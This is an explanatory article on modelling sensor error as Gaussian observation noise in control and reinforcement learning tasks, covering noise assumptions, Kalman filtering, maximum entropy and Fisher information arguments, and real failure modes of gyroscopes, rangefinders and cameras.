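# Gaussian observation noise as a model of sensor error in control tasks

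## What is observation noise in a control task?

Observation noise is the difference between the reading a controller receives from a sensor and the true value of the quantity being measured. Thermostats, autopilots and walking robots all act on such readings. In simulation, the readings start out perfect because the computer stores the exact position of every part, so researchers usually add errors on purpose. They customarily add a new random number to each reading at every time step, drawn from a normal distribution (the Gaussian, or bell curve) with mean zero. The errors of real sensors often behave differently. They may stay constant for hours, drift slowly, affect several sensors at once, or leave the controller with no reading at all.

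### The control loop

A room thermostat has all the parts. The room has a true temperature, which is the state of the system. A thermometer in the wall unit turns that temperature into a reading, the observation. A rule turns the reading into an action, for instance "below 20 °C, switch the heating on". Engineers call the rule a controller and machine-learning researchers call it a policy; the two words are interchangeable. The heating warms the room, and the thermometer takes its next reading. With x for the state, y for the observation, u for the action and t for the time step:

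yₜ = xₜ + vₜ
uₜ = π(yₜ)
xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

Here π is the policy, f is the physics of the room, and vₜ is the observation noise.

Trouble can also enter the loop elsewhere. Someone opens a window, and the room cools whatever the thermostat does: a disturbance to the system. Or the radiator valve sticks and lets through less hot water than the thermostat called for: noise on the action. With aₜ for the error in the action and dₜ for the disturbance, the last line becomes

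xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ + aₜ) + dₜ

The observation error vₜ does not appear there. A wrong reading affects the room's temperature only through the action that the policy bases on it. A heating system that ran on a clock, with no thermometer, would be unaffected by observation noise, but an open window would still cool the room.

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, tested these errors separately on a simulated cart-pole, a cart that balances a hinged pole by moving left and right. They disturbed observations by altering the four numbers that the controller receives (position, angle and the two velocities), actions by adding an extra force to the cart, and dynamics by tapping the top of the pole. The learned controllers tolerated errors in actions better than errors in observations.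 *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) reports the opposite for simulated navigation with a laser rangefinder (LiDAR), where randomly replacing some actions did more harm than adding Gaussian noise to the 64 laser readings. Neither ranking is strong evidence for a general rule, because a metre, a newton and a probability of acting at random have no common scale, and any comparison depends on which amounts are treated as equally large.

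In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) split one step of interaction into separate probability factors, including the observation given the state, p(o | s), and the next state given the state and action, p(s′ | s, a). They argue that robustness to a change in one factor does not establish robustness to a change in another. None of the studies they selected for comparison had tested a change in the observation mechanism.

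### Why a noisy sensor hides the state

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error from numerical rewards, usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out that the agent in an MDP may be quite unsure what its actions will do but always knows which state it is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent may not know its state. The model adds a set of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o once action a has led to state s′. Such a function can describe a noisy thermometer. If the thermometer's errors are Gaussian with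 a standard deviation (σ) of 0.3 °C, rooms at 20.0 °C and 20.6 °C are equally likely to produce a reading of 20.3 °C, so the thermostat cannot tell them apart from that reading alone. Earlier readings and actions can help, but a policy that uses only the latest reading ignores them.

The complete way to use that history is a belief state, a probability for every possible state, which the agent updates at each step:

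b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor O weights it by how probable the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a row, of which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes in the opposite direction. An agent that starts with equal belief in the three ordinary squares, moves east twice and never sees the goal assigns a probability of 0.736 to being in the rightmost square, even though all its observations were the same.

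For linear systems with Gaussian noise, the belief is also Gaussian. The Kalman filter updates it exactly with each new reading by combining the reading with a prediction, weighted according to their variances. Kaelbling and colleagues also describe a belief that a Gaussian can't represent, in which a robot is almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh.

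Even much cruder memory can help. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026), a study of flow control, describes an observer that predicts the next clean sensor values and then blends in the noisy measurement with a weight of one tenth, so only a tenth of each reading's new error enters the estimate. A controller that used these estimates without retraining reached an accumulated cost of 74.92 over eight new starting conditions. A controller trained with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 71.93, and the difference was within a margin fixed in advance.

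Adding random numbers to the input does not make a problem partially observable if the policy still receives the true state. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) describes runs in which the policy received the true state plus extra inputs of pure Gaussian noise. The learning algorithms still reached their best performance on three of four simulated tasks.

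### What "additive white Gaussian noise" assumes

The usual model draws vₜ from N(0, σ²), the normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For several sensors, the variance becomes a covariance matrix, σ²I. Engineers call this additive white Gaussian noise. The model makes six assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

The additive model assumes that the sensor would add the same error v whatever the state x is. This is a stronger claim than y = x + v alone, which can always be made true by defining v as y − x. A scale error violates the assumption. A thermometer that multiplies the temperature by 1.05 reads 10.5 at 10 °C and 21 at 20 °C, so its error grows with the temperature. Adding noise can also produce invalid values. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) adds independent noise to each component of a quaternion,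 four numbers that encode a drone's orientation and whose squares must sum to one. After the addition, the squares generally no longer sum to one unless someone rescales the components. Isaac Lab, a toolkit for training robots in simulation, lets users choose whether noise adds to a reading or scales it, with addition as the default, according to its *Source code for isaaclab.utils.noise.noise_cfg*.

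The spread of the error must also not depend on the state. With signal-dependent noise, the errors are still random and centred on zero, but they scatter more widely in some states than in others. For example, a rangefinder may be less precise for distant objects than for near ones, in which case a single σ can be right at only one distance.

The assumption of mean zero excludes bias, an error that stays constant over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish) or longer, such as the error of a thermostat mounted above a lamp that is always on. For a robot hand that assembles small parts, *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) names two plausible causes of bias: a misalignment between the coordinate frames of simulation and reality, and errors in the estimated camera parameters. Experimenters imitate bias with per-episode noise, which they draw once and hold for the whole episode,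 unlike per-step noise, which they redraw at every time step. Per-episode errors can average out to zero over many episodes, but the controller faces the same error throughout each one, so whether the noise has mean zero depends on whether the mean is taken across episodes or within one.

Noise is "white" if its errors are independent over time, so the error at one step gives no hint of the error at the next. Drift is not white, because it changes slowly and neighbouring readings err in the same direction, as when the afternoon sun moves across the wall where a thermostat hangs. A simple model of drift is vₜ = ρvₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where εₜ is new, independent noise at each step and ρ is a constant between zero and one. The errors are white when ρ = 0 and wander when ρ is close to one. A histogram of the errors does not distinguish white noise from drift, since shuffling the errors would remove the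 drift without changing the histogram.

The matrix I in σ²I means that errors are independent across sensors. When sensors share a power supply, a mounting or a clock, one cause can disturb them together, producing a correlated failure. The benefit of a redundant sensor therefore depends on whether the errors are independent. A Gaussian error exceeds 3σ about 27 times in 10,000 readings, so two independent thermometers both have errors that large at the same moment about once in 137,000 readings. If a faulty power supply causes the large errors in both, the second thermometer adds almost no protection. The same question arises in simulators. Isaac Lab's *Release Notes* record a change that makes its bias model apply a separate bias to each feature of the observation, whereas a single common offset would move all features together.

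The last property is the bell shape, which has good physical and mathematical arguments for it but makes very large errors almost impossible. An error beyond 5σ occurs about once in 1.7 million readings, or every twenty days for a thermometer that takes one reading a second. In a heavy-tailed distribution with the same variance, such outliers are far more frequent. For example, if 99% of errors come from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.5 and the remaining 1% from one with standard deviation 8.7, the overall standard deviation is still about 1, but the thermometer has an error beyond 5 roughly every three minutes. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* presents its zero-mean Gaussian noise as a model of both random noise and occasional outliers. It is a weak model of outliers, because with the σ of 1 cm per axis that the study used in training, an error of more than 5 cm along a given axis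 would hardly ever occur.

Some faults make the form y = x + v meaningless. In dropout, a sensor's reading is lost, and the system often replaces it with zero or the last value received. If a broken wire makes the thermostat read zero, the "noise" is v = −x, which is just the state with its sign reversed. A stuck sensor repeats one value while the room warms or cools. Under a delay of k steps, the controller receives yₜ = xₜ₋ₖ, a correct reading of a past state, so the error is zero whenever the system stands still. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes delays that give the agent outdated information from those that postpone its control, and reports that motion signals in the human brain take about 100 milliseconds to travel from the eye's receptors to the higher visual areas. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* treats Gaussian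 noise, dropped readings, stuck readings and delay as separate faults with separate settings. For dropped and stuck sensors, the experimenter sets the probability and length of a fault. Both types of fault markedly lowered final performance.

### Three uses of artificial noise

A corruption model is the rule an experimenter uses to alter true readings. People use such models for three purposes. The first is to describe a sensor, in which case the noise should match that sensor, and recordings from it can be used to check the match. The second is to help training. Here the noise need not resemble any sensor, as long as the policy does better on the real machine. Domain randomization, which means training in simulation with randomly varied physics and sensor errors, serves this purpose. The third is to test robustness, where a good corruption model predicts which policies will fail in service.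 *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies both training for transfer to real hardware and the study of robustness among the motives of earlier work that added noise to simulators.

The user of the simulator makes this choice. The developers of MuJoCo (2024), a physics engine for simulating robots, removed its built-in sensor noise, partly because users could not reproduce the random draws and partly because the developers considered noise the user's responsibility. They kept a field where users can store a standard deviation for their own purposes. The quadrotor study explicitly uses noise as a training aid. It adds Gaussian errors with σ between 0.001 and 0.002 to every measured component to make the policy more robust to sensor noise. Those values could work well in training even if no drone's sensors behaved that way, but using them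 to describe real sensors would require supporting measurements.

Success with Gaussian noise in one use does not justify another use. *Knowledge-Guided Hierarchical Policy Learning for High-Precision Cylindrical Assembly under Tight Tolerances* (2026) adds N(0, σ²) to a simulated robot's twelve state variables to represent the uncertainties of the real environment. In the last 400 of 2,000 episodes, the success rate was 98.7% without noise, 97.4% at σ = 0.02, 62.0% at σ = 0.1 and 32.8% at σ = 0.2. The paper concludes that the method is robust and transfers well to real applications. But success rose between the first 400 episodes and the last 400 at every noise level, which suggests that the policy was still learning under the noise during the episodes used to evaluate it. The results support the narrower claim that the method can learn this task under moderate white noise. They do not show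 how the policy would perform with a camera mounted two millimetres out of position.

On a cart-pole task, Glossop and colleagues trained policies on clean readings and found that they held up well when tested with white noise in the observations. When the team instead added white observation noise during training, the average normalised return (the reward collected in an episode, adjusted for its length) fell to nearly zero. The team tried longer training runs only with noise on the dynamics, so more training might conceivably have rescued the policies trained with observation noise.

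In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, testing the robot hand with zero-mean Gaussian noise alone would have missed a weakness to bias. Policies trained with this noise kept a goal-reaching reward above 60% even when σ rose to 3 cm, three times the training value. The paper also tested constant offsets that lasted a whole episode. On a syringe task, the larger offsets made the policy perform worse than a baseline that used only proprioception, the hand's sense of its own joints.

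## Why is sensor error so often modelled as Gaussian?

The practice of modelling errors as Gaussian is much older than reinforcement learning, and so are objections to it. In *Probability Theory* (2003), the physicist E. T. Jaynes recalls that the mathematician William Feller objected to Gaussian models because real errors almost never follow a Gaussian distribution. Jaynes and others kept using the models and got good results in parameter estimation. He quotes the statistician George Barnard, who asked in 1983, "Why have we for so long managed with normality assumptions?" Because feedback control differs from parameter estimation, each of the usual answers needs checking before anyone applies it to a controller.

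### The central limit theorem

According to the central limit theorem, a sum of many small random errors is approximately Gaussian even if the individual errors are not. *Why are normal distributions normal* quotes scientific and engineering textbooks that explain bell curves this way.

The sum of just twelve independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, is close to Gaussian near its centre. After subtracting 6, the result has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it lies within one standard deviation of zero about 68% of the time, as a Gaussian does. Far from the centre the match is poor. A result beyond 5 is about 137 times rarer than under a Gaussian, and a result beyond 6 is impossible. The central limit theorem is therefore a better guide to typical sensor errors than to how often very large ones occur.

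The central limit theorem supports a Gaussian model of sensor error only when the error is the sum of many nearly independent causes, each with finite variance and none dominant. Even slight dependence can matter a great deal. If a reading contains 100 independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum has a variance of 1. But if a tenth of each error's variance comes from a common cause, such as the temperature of the circuit board, that shifts all 100 errors equally, the independent parts contribute a variance of 0.9 and the common part contributes 10. The total error then has roughly the distribution of the common part, which may not be Gaussian.

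If the causes of error have infinite variance, adding more of them may not bring the total closer to a Gaussian. For example, if a spinning lamp flashes at random moments towards a long straight wall, the spots it lights follow a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance. The average position of 1,000 spots varies as widely as the position of one.

Thermal noise in a resistor meets the conditions almost perfectly. Heat keeps an enormous number of electrons in random motion, and each contributes a tiny voltage. For a 10 kΩ resistor at room temperature, the sum has a standard deviation of about 1.3 microvolts over a bandwidth of 10 kHz. Thermal noise is also close to white, because collisions scatter the electrons so quickly that their motion at one reading is almost independent of their motion at the next.

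The central limit theorem describes the sum of many small errors at one moment, so a sequence of sensor errors can be Gaussian and still strongly correlated, as it often is in electronics. *Gaussian Assumption* (Park, Serpedin and Qaraqe, 2012) points out that correlated noise is often inevitable in practice because the data have passed through a filter. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the mean is zero. If 100 small errors each have a mean of 0.01, their sum has a mean of 1.

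### Maximum entropy

Jaynes is best known for a principle that requires no knowledge of physical causes. *Honesty in Inference* (American Scientist, 2004) explains it as a rule for choosing, from all the distributions that agree with what we know, the one that leaves the most uncertainty, because any other would imply knowledge we don't have.

Entropy is the measure of uncertainty. For an error v with probability density p(v), it is

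h(p) = −∫ p(v) ln p(v) dv

Let g be the Gaussian density with mean zero and variance σ², and let p be any other density with the same mean and variance. The logarithm of g is −½ ln(2πσ²) − v²/(2σ²). It depends on v only through v², so its average is the same under p as under g. This gives

∫ p ln(p/g) dv = h(g) − h(p)

The left side is a standard measure of how far p departs from g, and it is never negative, so no distribution with variance σ² has more entropy than the Gaussian. For σ = 1, the entropy is 1.42 for the Gaussian, 1.35 for the Laplace distribution (which has a sharp peak and heavier tails) and 1.24 for a uniform distribution.

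The maximum-entropy distribution depends on what one claims to know about the error. If a datasheet gives only a maximum error of ±a, the distribution is uniform between −a and a. If one knows only the average absolute error about zero, it is a Laplace distribution. If one knows only the mean and the variance, it is Gaussian, so the user has to supply the zero mean.

If the user specifies only the variance at each time step, the maximum entropy principle gives errors that are independent over time, because the entropy of the whole sequence is highest when its members are independent. This independence is a default for lack of information, and it can make averaged readings seem more accurate than they are. With σ = 0.3 °C, the average of 100 independent thermometer errors has a standard deviation of 0.03 °C. If the thermometer makes the same error 100 times, the standard deviation of the average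 is still 0.3 °C. If the user also specifies the correlation between successive errors, the principle gives a correlated Gaussian sequence, which can represent drift.

### Fisher information and the "least favourable" noise

A third argument presents Gaussian noise as the pessimist's choice. Suppose that someone wants to estimate a constant from n independent readings with error density p(v). The Fisher information of the noise is

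J = E[(d ln p(v)/dv)²]

The Fisher information J of a single reading is large when the error density changes steeply, since a small shift in the true value then makes the same reading much more or less probable. By the Cramér-Rao bound, no unbiased estimate of the true value from n independent readings can have a variance below 1/(nJ).

Park and colleagues prove that the Gaussian has the least Fisher information for a given covariance. For a single error the proof takes a few lines. Write s(v) for d ln p(v)/dv. For a Gaussian of variance σ², the corresponding function is −v/σ². The average squared difference between the two can't be negative:

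0 ≤ E[(s(v) + v/σ²)²] = J + (2/σ²)E[v s(v)] + 1/σ²

Integration by parts gives E[v s(v)] = −1, so the right side equals J − 1/σ². Hence J is at least 1/σ², and only the Gaussian reaches that minimum. Laplace noise of the same variance has J = 2/σ², so with many readings a good estimator can achieve half the error variance possible under Gaussian noise. A designer who optimises the bound under Gaussian noise therefore prepares for the largest bound that any noise of that covariance could produce. Park and colleagues apply this to choosing a test signal for measuring a communication channel.

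A controller that works well under Gaussian noise may not work well under other noise of the same variance. The theorem compares the best estimators, each designed for its own noise distribution, but a controller already in service stays the same when the noise changes. If it averages n readings with independent noise of variance σ², the average has an error variance of σ²/n whatever the noise distribution, so Gaussian and Laplace errors do equal harm.

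Other controllers can do far worse under non-Gaussian noise. Suppose a controller shuts down a motor whenever a reading is at least 5σ from the set point, and the true value is exactly at the set point. If the error is zero in 96% of readings, +5σ in 2% and −5σ in 2%, its variance is 0.04 × 25σ² = σ², and on average one reading in 25 triggers a shutdown. Gaussian noise of the same variance would almost never trigger one. However, an estimator designed for the non-Gaussian noise can avoid nearly all of this error when measuring a constant, because the most common value among several readings is nearly always exactly right.

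The equal-covariance condition also excludes the comparison between white Gaussian noise and an offset drawn from N(0, σ²) once per episode and held fixed. The two have the same standard deviation at each step, but averaging within the episode reduces only the white noise, so even the best estimator does worse with the fixed offset.

The justification from estimation theory also has limits. In *The Gaussian data assumption does not always lead to the largest Cramér-Rao bound*, Delmas and Abeida (2026) describe the general claim that Gaussian data give the largest bound as a common misconception. They give three conditions for the claim to hold: the distribution is symmetric about its mean, the quantity to estimate affects the mean, and there is no additional unknown parameter. Symmetry matters because it separates estimating the mean from estimating the variance.

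Delmas and Abeida's counterexamples concern estimating σ² from recordings, which anyone calibrating a noise model has to do. Under Laplace noise, the lower bound on the variance of that estimate is twice the Gaussian bound, and it grows without limit as distributions in the same family become more sharply peaked. They also study the gamma distribution, which for whole-number α is the distribution of a sum of α independent exponential variables. For large α, its bound exceeds the Gaussian one by a fraction of about 5/(3α), or 1.7% for α = 100. The excess disappears as α grows, as the central limit theorem would suggest.

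The worst noise can also depend on the quantity being measured. Huang (2023), in *The existence of the least favorable noise*, takes the distribution of a random quantity X as given and looks for the noise Y that maximises the error of the best estimate of X from X + Y. This noise need not be Gaussian. Suppose X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y is independent of X with the same distribution. Half the time the reading is 0 and gives no information about X, so the best estimate has a mean squared error of ½. No other independent noise with mean zero and variance 1 can cause a larger error, because using half the reading as the estimate always gives an error of ½. Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance causes a smaller error.

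### The Kalman filter and the separation principle

Gaussian errors also make the calculations short. Suppose a controller predicts that the water level in a tank is 10 cm, with a variance of 4 cm². A sensor with an error variance of 1 cm² then reads 12 cm. Given both pieces of information, the probability density of the true level x is proportional to

exp(−(x − 10)²/8) · exp(−(x − 12)²/2)

The combined exponent is quadratic in x, so the result is another Gaussian. The reciprocals of the variances add up to 1/4 + 1/1 = 1.25, which makes the new variance 1/1.25 = 0.8. The new mean is 0.8 × (10/4 + 12/1) = 11.6. Engineers usually write this with a gain K, the fraction of the gap between prediction and reading by which they correct the prediction. With P for the variance of the prediction and R for that of the reading:

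K = P/(P + R) = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8
estimate = 10 + 0.8 × (12 − 10) = 11.6
new variance = (1 − K)P = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8

This is the update step of the Kalman filter for a single quantity. Before the next reading, the filter predicts the new level from the known physics and increases the variance to allow for disturbances. It stores only one mean and one variance, however many readings it has processed, which helped engineers fit an early version into the Apollo navigation computer. With other error distributions, exact calculations can grow quickly. If each error comes from one of two Gaussians, the exact density of the level is a mixture of two Gaussians after one reading and of 1,024 after ten.

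But the gain does not depend on the bell shape. Assume only that the prediction error and the reading error have mean zero, variances P and R, and no correlation with each other. For any gain K, the mean squared error of the corrected estimate is

(1 − K)²P + K²R

Setting the derivative to zero gives K = P/(P + R), as before, and the remaining error is again 0.8. *Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter* (2024) lists the belief that the filter requires strictly Gaussian noise among the most common misconceptions about it. The paper concludes that the filter minimises mean squared error without any Gaussian assumption, but for non-Gaussian noise this is guaranteed only among linear estimators, and a nonlinear one may do better. For instance, taking the most common reading beats any weighted average under the three-valued noise that shut down the motor. Filters that resist outliers also rely on nonlinear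 estimation.

Mistakes about the mean or independence are more serious. If the tank's sensor reads 2 cm too high on average, the mean squared error after one update is 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × (1 + 2²) = 3.36, while the filter still calculates a variance of 0.8.

Without that offset, if the level stays constant and the sensor repeats exactly the same random error at the second reading, that reading contains no new information. The formula still treats it as independent evidence and lowers the calculated variance from 0.8 to 0.44, while the actual variance rises slightly, to 0.84. After 100 such readings, the calculated variance is about 0.01 and the actual variance is nearly 1.

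When Rudolf Kálmán published his filter in 1960, he assumed dynamic systems driven by independent, zero-mean Gaussian sources. A designer can therefore model drift with its own random source and estimate it along with the water level, but only if they know about the drift.

The filter is also half of a controller. In the simplest case the system is linear, with disturbance wₜ and reading error vₜ:

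xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + b uₜ + wₜ
yₜ = xₜ + vₜ

The designer wants to minimise the expected sum of q xₜ² + r uₜ², where q and r set the relative weights of deviations and control effort. By the separation principle, the designer can first find the best rule for a perfectly known state, uₜ = −L xₜ, and then replace xₜ with the Kalman estimate x̂ₜ. The gain L does not depend on the noise, and the filter's gain does not depend on q or r.

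Estimation and control can be handled separately because the controller knows its own actions. An action shifts the true state and the predicted state by the same amount, so it cancels out of the estimation error. The expected squared state is E[xₜ²] = E[x̂ₜ²] + Pₜ, where Pₜ is the variance of that error, and no choice of action can change Pₜ. The resulting linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller has the lowest average cost of any controller if the noise is Gaussian with the assumed variances, and the lowest of any linear controller if the noise is white with the same variances but not Gaussian. It can still have poor stability margins.

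### Convenience in learned control

Training a neural network by trial and error uses none of these formulas. The learning algorithm needs only samples of corrupted readings, and a computer can generate drift or dropout almost as easily as white noise. The tractability argument then reduces to convenience. Gaussian noise has one parameter and takes one line of code, for instance `y = x + sigma * rng.standard_normal(x.shape)`, but per-episode noise takes only about two lines.

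Recent papers differ considerably in how much noise they add and why. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that rewards predictable, repetitive movement. *HypEMBER* (Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues, 2026) trains an ensemble of policies for systems whose physical parameters vary. *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions* (Rodić, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, compares policies with and without memory and training noise. The table compares them with the quadrotor study from the previous section.

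| Study | Task | Gaussian noise on observations | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Eight simulated movement and balancing tasks | In testing, σ = 0.02 to 0.1 | Agents inevitably meet small variations from sensor noise and unmodelled dynamics |
| Botteghi and colleagues | Stabilising a chaotic equation that describes, among other things, flame fronts | In testing, 0 to 40% of the signal | Sensor imperfections, numerical errors and external disturbances |
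| Rodić | Cart-pole and simulated motorway driving | In testing, σ = 0 to 0.5; in training, σ = 0.1 in one passage and 0.2 in another | Gaussian noise "closely models real sensor error" |
| *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* | Holding a small drone at a set point | In training, σ = 0.001 for position and velocity, 0.002 for orientation and angular velocity | Robustness to sensor noise in real-time use |

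Most of these reasons explain why there should be noise, but not why it should be Gaussian. For example, Botteghi and colleagues list numerical errors, which are usually repeatable, since the same solver with the same settings makes the same error from the same starting point. They also use a zero-mean Gaussian for errors in a physical parameter, but in a real system a misjudged parameter would normally stay wrong by the same amount throughout a run.

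Rodić gives a reason for choosing a Gaussian distribution but no sensor measurements to support it, and the σ values make that reason hard to accept. The thesis adds noise with the same σ to all four cart-pole readings. In the standard version of that task, an episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, or about 0.21 radians. A σ of 0.5 therefore means angle errors with a standard deviation of 29 degrees, more than twice the tilt that counts as failure. At that noise level, the standard policy's average return fell from nearly 500 to about 160. This shows how the policy performs under extreme noise, but little about how it would perform with a plausible angle sensor.

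If the drone's positions are in metres, as the paper's altitude limits imply, a σ of 0.001 is one millimetre. That is reasonable for an indoor motion-capture system but thousands of times too small for ordinary satellite navigation, so the number is meaningful only for a particular sensor and unit. You and colleagues use one range of σ for tasks whose readings include different physical quantities, so the same σ may be a large error for one reading and a negligible one for another. Botteghi and colleagues instead scale the noise to the signal, and they usually see a large drop in performance at a noise level somewhere between 10% and 30%.

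Assuming that errors are independent from step to step may also affect the results. In Rodić's cart-pole tests, a policy with memory scored 229 lower than the plain policy when there was no noise, but 132 higher at σ = 0.5. This may be because memory lets the policy average out errors that change at every step. It could not average out a constant offset, such as one from a badly mounted sensor, so the advantage might not carry over to such a sensor.

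### Which assumptions do these reasons support?

The central limit theorem supports a Gaussian model as a description of a sensor if the sensor's error is the sum of many small, nearly independent causes. Maximum entropy supports choosing the model when only the mean and variance are known, and Fisher information supports choosing it when the designer can still use the best estimator for whatever noise occurs. Convenience is a reason to use any noise model that is easy to program, Gaussian or not. The Kalman filter and the separation principle make it attractive to assume that errors are additive and memoryless, with zero mean and known variance, but this does not show that a sensor's errors have those properties.

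None of these reasons is evidence that sensor errors have zero mean or are independent over time. Engineers usually justify the zero-mean assumption by calibration, in which they measure a sensor's offset and subtract it. Some offset remains if they misjudge it or if it changes afterwards. Justifying independence requires either a physical argument, as for thermal noise, or recordings in which successive errors are uncorrelated. Most of the theory supports the bell shape, but the Kalman filter's mean squared error depends only on means, variances and correlations, so it would be the same for noise of another shape if those were unchanged.

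## How do real sensors go wrong?

Different kinds of sensors violate different assumptions of the white Gaussian model. For gyroscopes, engineers have a standard plot that separates white noise from slower errors. For most other sensors, they have to consider the physical causes one at a time.

### Gyroscopes and accelerometers

A gyroscope measures how fast something is turning. A robot gets its heading by adding up the readings over time, so it also adds up their errors.

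Suppose a gyroscope has white noise of 0.005 degrees per second per root hertz. Averaging reduces this noise in proportion to the square root of the averaging time, so a one-second average has a standard deviation of 0.005°/s and a 100-second average has one of 0.0005°/s. The heading error from the noise grows as 0.005 × √t degrees, reaching about 0.04° after 60 seconds. A constant bias of 0.01°/s would add 0.6° in the same minute, about fifteen times as much. These values are illustrative, and a designer should use those from the actual sensor's datasheet.

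The bias would be hard to spot in the raw readings. If each reading is an average over a hundredth of a second, the white noise in it has a standard deviation of 0.05°/s, five times the bias. But after a quarter of a second, the bias causes more heading error than the noise typically does. After an hour, the bias has contributed 36° and the noise about 0.3°.

An accelerometer measures acceleration, so a robot must integrate its readings twice to estimate position. A bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, produces an error of ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres after a minute. White noise of 0.001 m/s² per root hertz produces an error of about 0.27 metres in the same time. Gyroscope errors can make this worse by corrupting the robot's tilt estimate. A tilt error of 0.6° adds a false horizontal acceleration of 0.1 m/s² from gravity, ten times the accelerometer's bias.

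Engineers separate these errors with the Allan deviation, which the physicist David Allan introduced in the 1960s to study atomic clocks. They leave the gyroscope motionless for several hours and record its output. They then cut the recording into blocks of length τ, take the average ȳ of each block, and compare each average with the next:

σ_A²(τ) = ½ · mean of (ȳₖ₊₁ − ȳₖ)²

The factor ½ makes the result equal the variance of a block average if the noise is white. Plotting σ_A against τ for many block lengths on logarithmic axes gives a curve whose slope depends on the type of error.

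| Slope | Type of error | As the blocks get longer |
|---|---|---|
| −½ | White noise | Neighbouring averages agree better, in proportion to 1/√τ |
| 0 | Bias instability, a slow wandering of the offset | Neighbouring averages differ by about the same amount |
| +½ | Random walk, in which each error is the previous error plus a new random step | Neighbouring averages differ more |

A typical curve falls, levels off and then rises. For the gyroscope above, averaging reduces the white noise from 0.005°/s at one second to 0.0005°/s at 100 seconds. If the curve levels off there, averaging for longer doesn't improve the estimate of the bias. With pure white noise, a 10,000-second average would be ten times more accurate than a 100-second one. The rising part corresponds to the drift model from the first section, vₜ = ρvₜ₋₁ + εₜ, with ρ = 1.

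The Allan deviation does not detect a constant bias. Such a bias shifts every block average equally and disappears when the averages are subtracted from each other, so a gyroscope with a bias of 0.01°/s has the same curve as one with no bias. The "bias instability" on a datasheet therefore describes how much the bias wanders and gives no limit on its size. The sensor is at rest during the test, so the test also misses errors that appear only when the sensor moves. For example, a gyroscope that reads 1% too high makes no extra error at rest but is 3.6° out after a full turn.

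### Range finders

A laser or sonar range finder sends out a pulse and calculates the distance to an object from the time the echo takes to return. In *Probabilistic Robotics* (2005), a standard textbook, Sebastian Thrun, Wolfram Burgard and Dieter Fox model the reading z as a mixture of four distributions:

p(z) = w₁·p_hit(z) + w₂·p_short(z) + w₃·p_max(z) + w₄·p_rand(z)

The weights add up to one. The first distribution, p_hit, is a Gaussian centred on the true distance to the mapped object. The second, p_short, is an exponential distribution that covers people and other unmapped objects. It stops at the true distance because only something nearer than the mapped object can block the beam. The third, p_max, puts all its probability on the maximum range, which many sensors return when they receive no echo, for instance because a dark surface absorbed the pulse. The fourth, p_rand, is uniform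 over the whole range and covers unexplained readings, such as those caused by one sonar picking up another's pulse.

The mixture can be very different from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. Suppose a wall is 3 metres away and the maximum range is 10 metres. Let the four weights be 0.90, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, with a σ of 2 cm for p_hit and a length scale of 1 metre for p_short. Nine readings in ten are correct to within a few centimetres, but the mean error is about +0.19 metres, mostly because of the missing echoes, and the standard deviation is about 1.5 metres. A Gaussian that wide would make ordinary readings far too noisy, while one with a σ of 2 cm would leave out the bad readings.

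The formula describes one beam at one moment, but a person standing in front of a robot blocks many neighbouring beams, and blocks them again in the next scan. Thrun, Burgard and Fox multiply the probabilities of the beams as if their errors were independent, but warn that this is true only in an ideal case. Simulations often leave out all of this structure. For instance, *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024) represents an attack on a laser rangefinder by adding strong Gaussian noise to every point.

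### Cameras

Even a perfect camera would produce noisy images, because light arrives as separate photons at random moments. If a pixel collects n photons on average, the count has a standard deviation of √n. The standard deviation is therefore 10 photons (10%) for a dark pixel that averages 100 photons, and 100 photons (1%) for a bright pixel that averages 10,000. This shot noise is independent from pixel to pixel and from frame to frame, and it is nearly Gaussian when n is large, but its standard deviation depends on the brightness of the scene, which violates the assumption of a constant σ.

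Glare breaks more of the Gaussian model's assumptions. Once a pixel is full, extra light doesn't change its reading. If the limit is 10,000 photons, the pixel gives the same value for 20,000 photons as for 50,000, so the error is always negative and grows with brightness. Neighbouring pixels usually fill up together, and they stay full while the sun or headlight is in view.

Motion blur depends on how the robot moves. If a camera turns at 90° per second with an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the view shifts by 0.9° during the exposure. At 0.1° per pixel, that smears each point across nine pixels. The images are therefore blurriest during fast manoeuvres.

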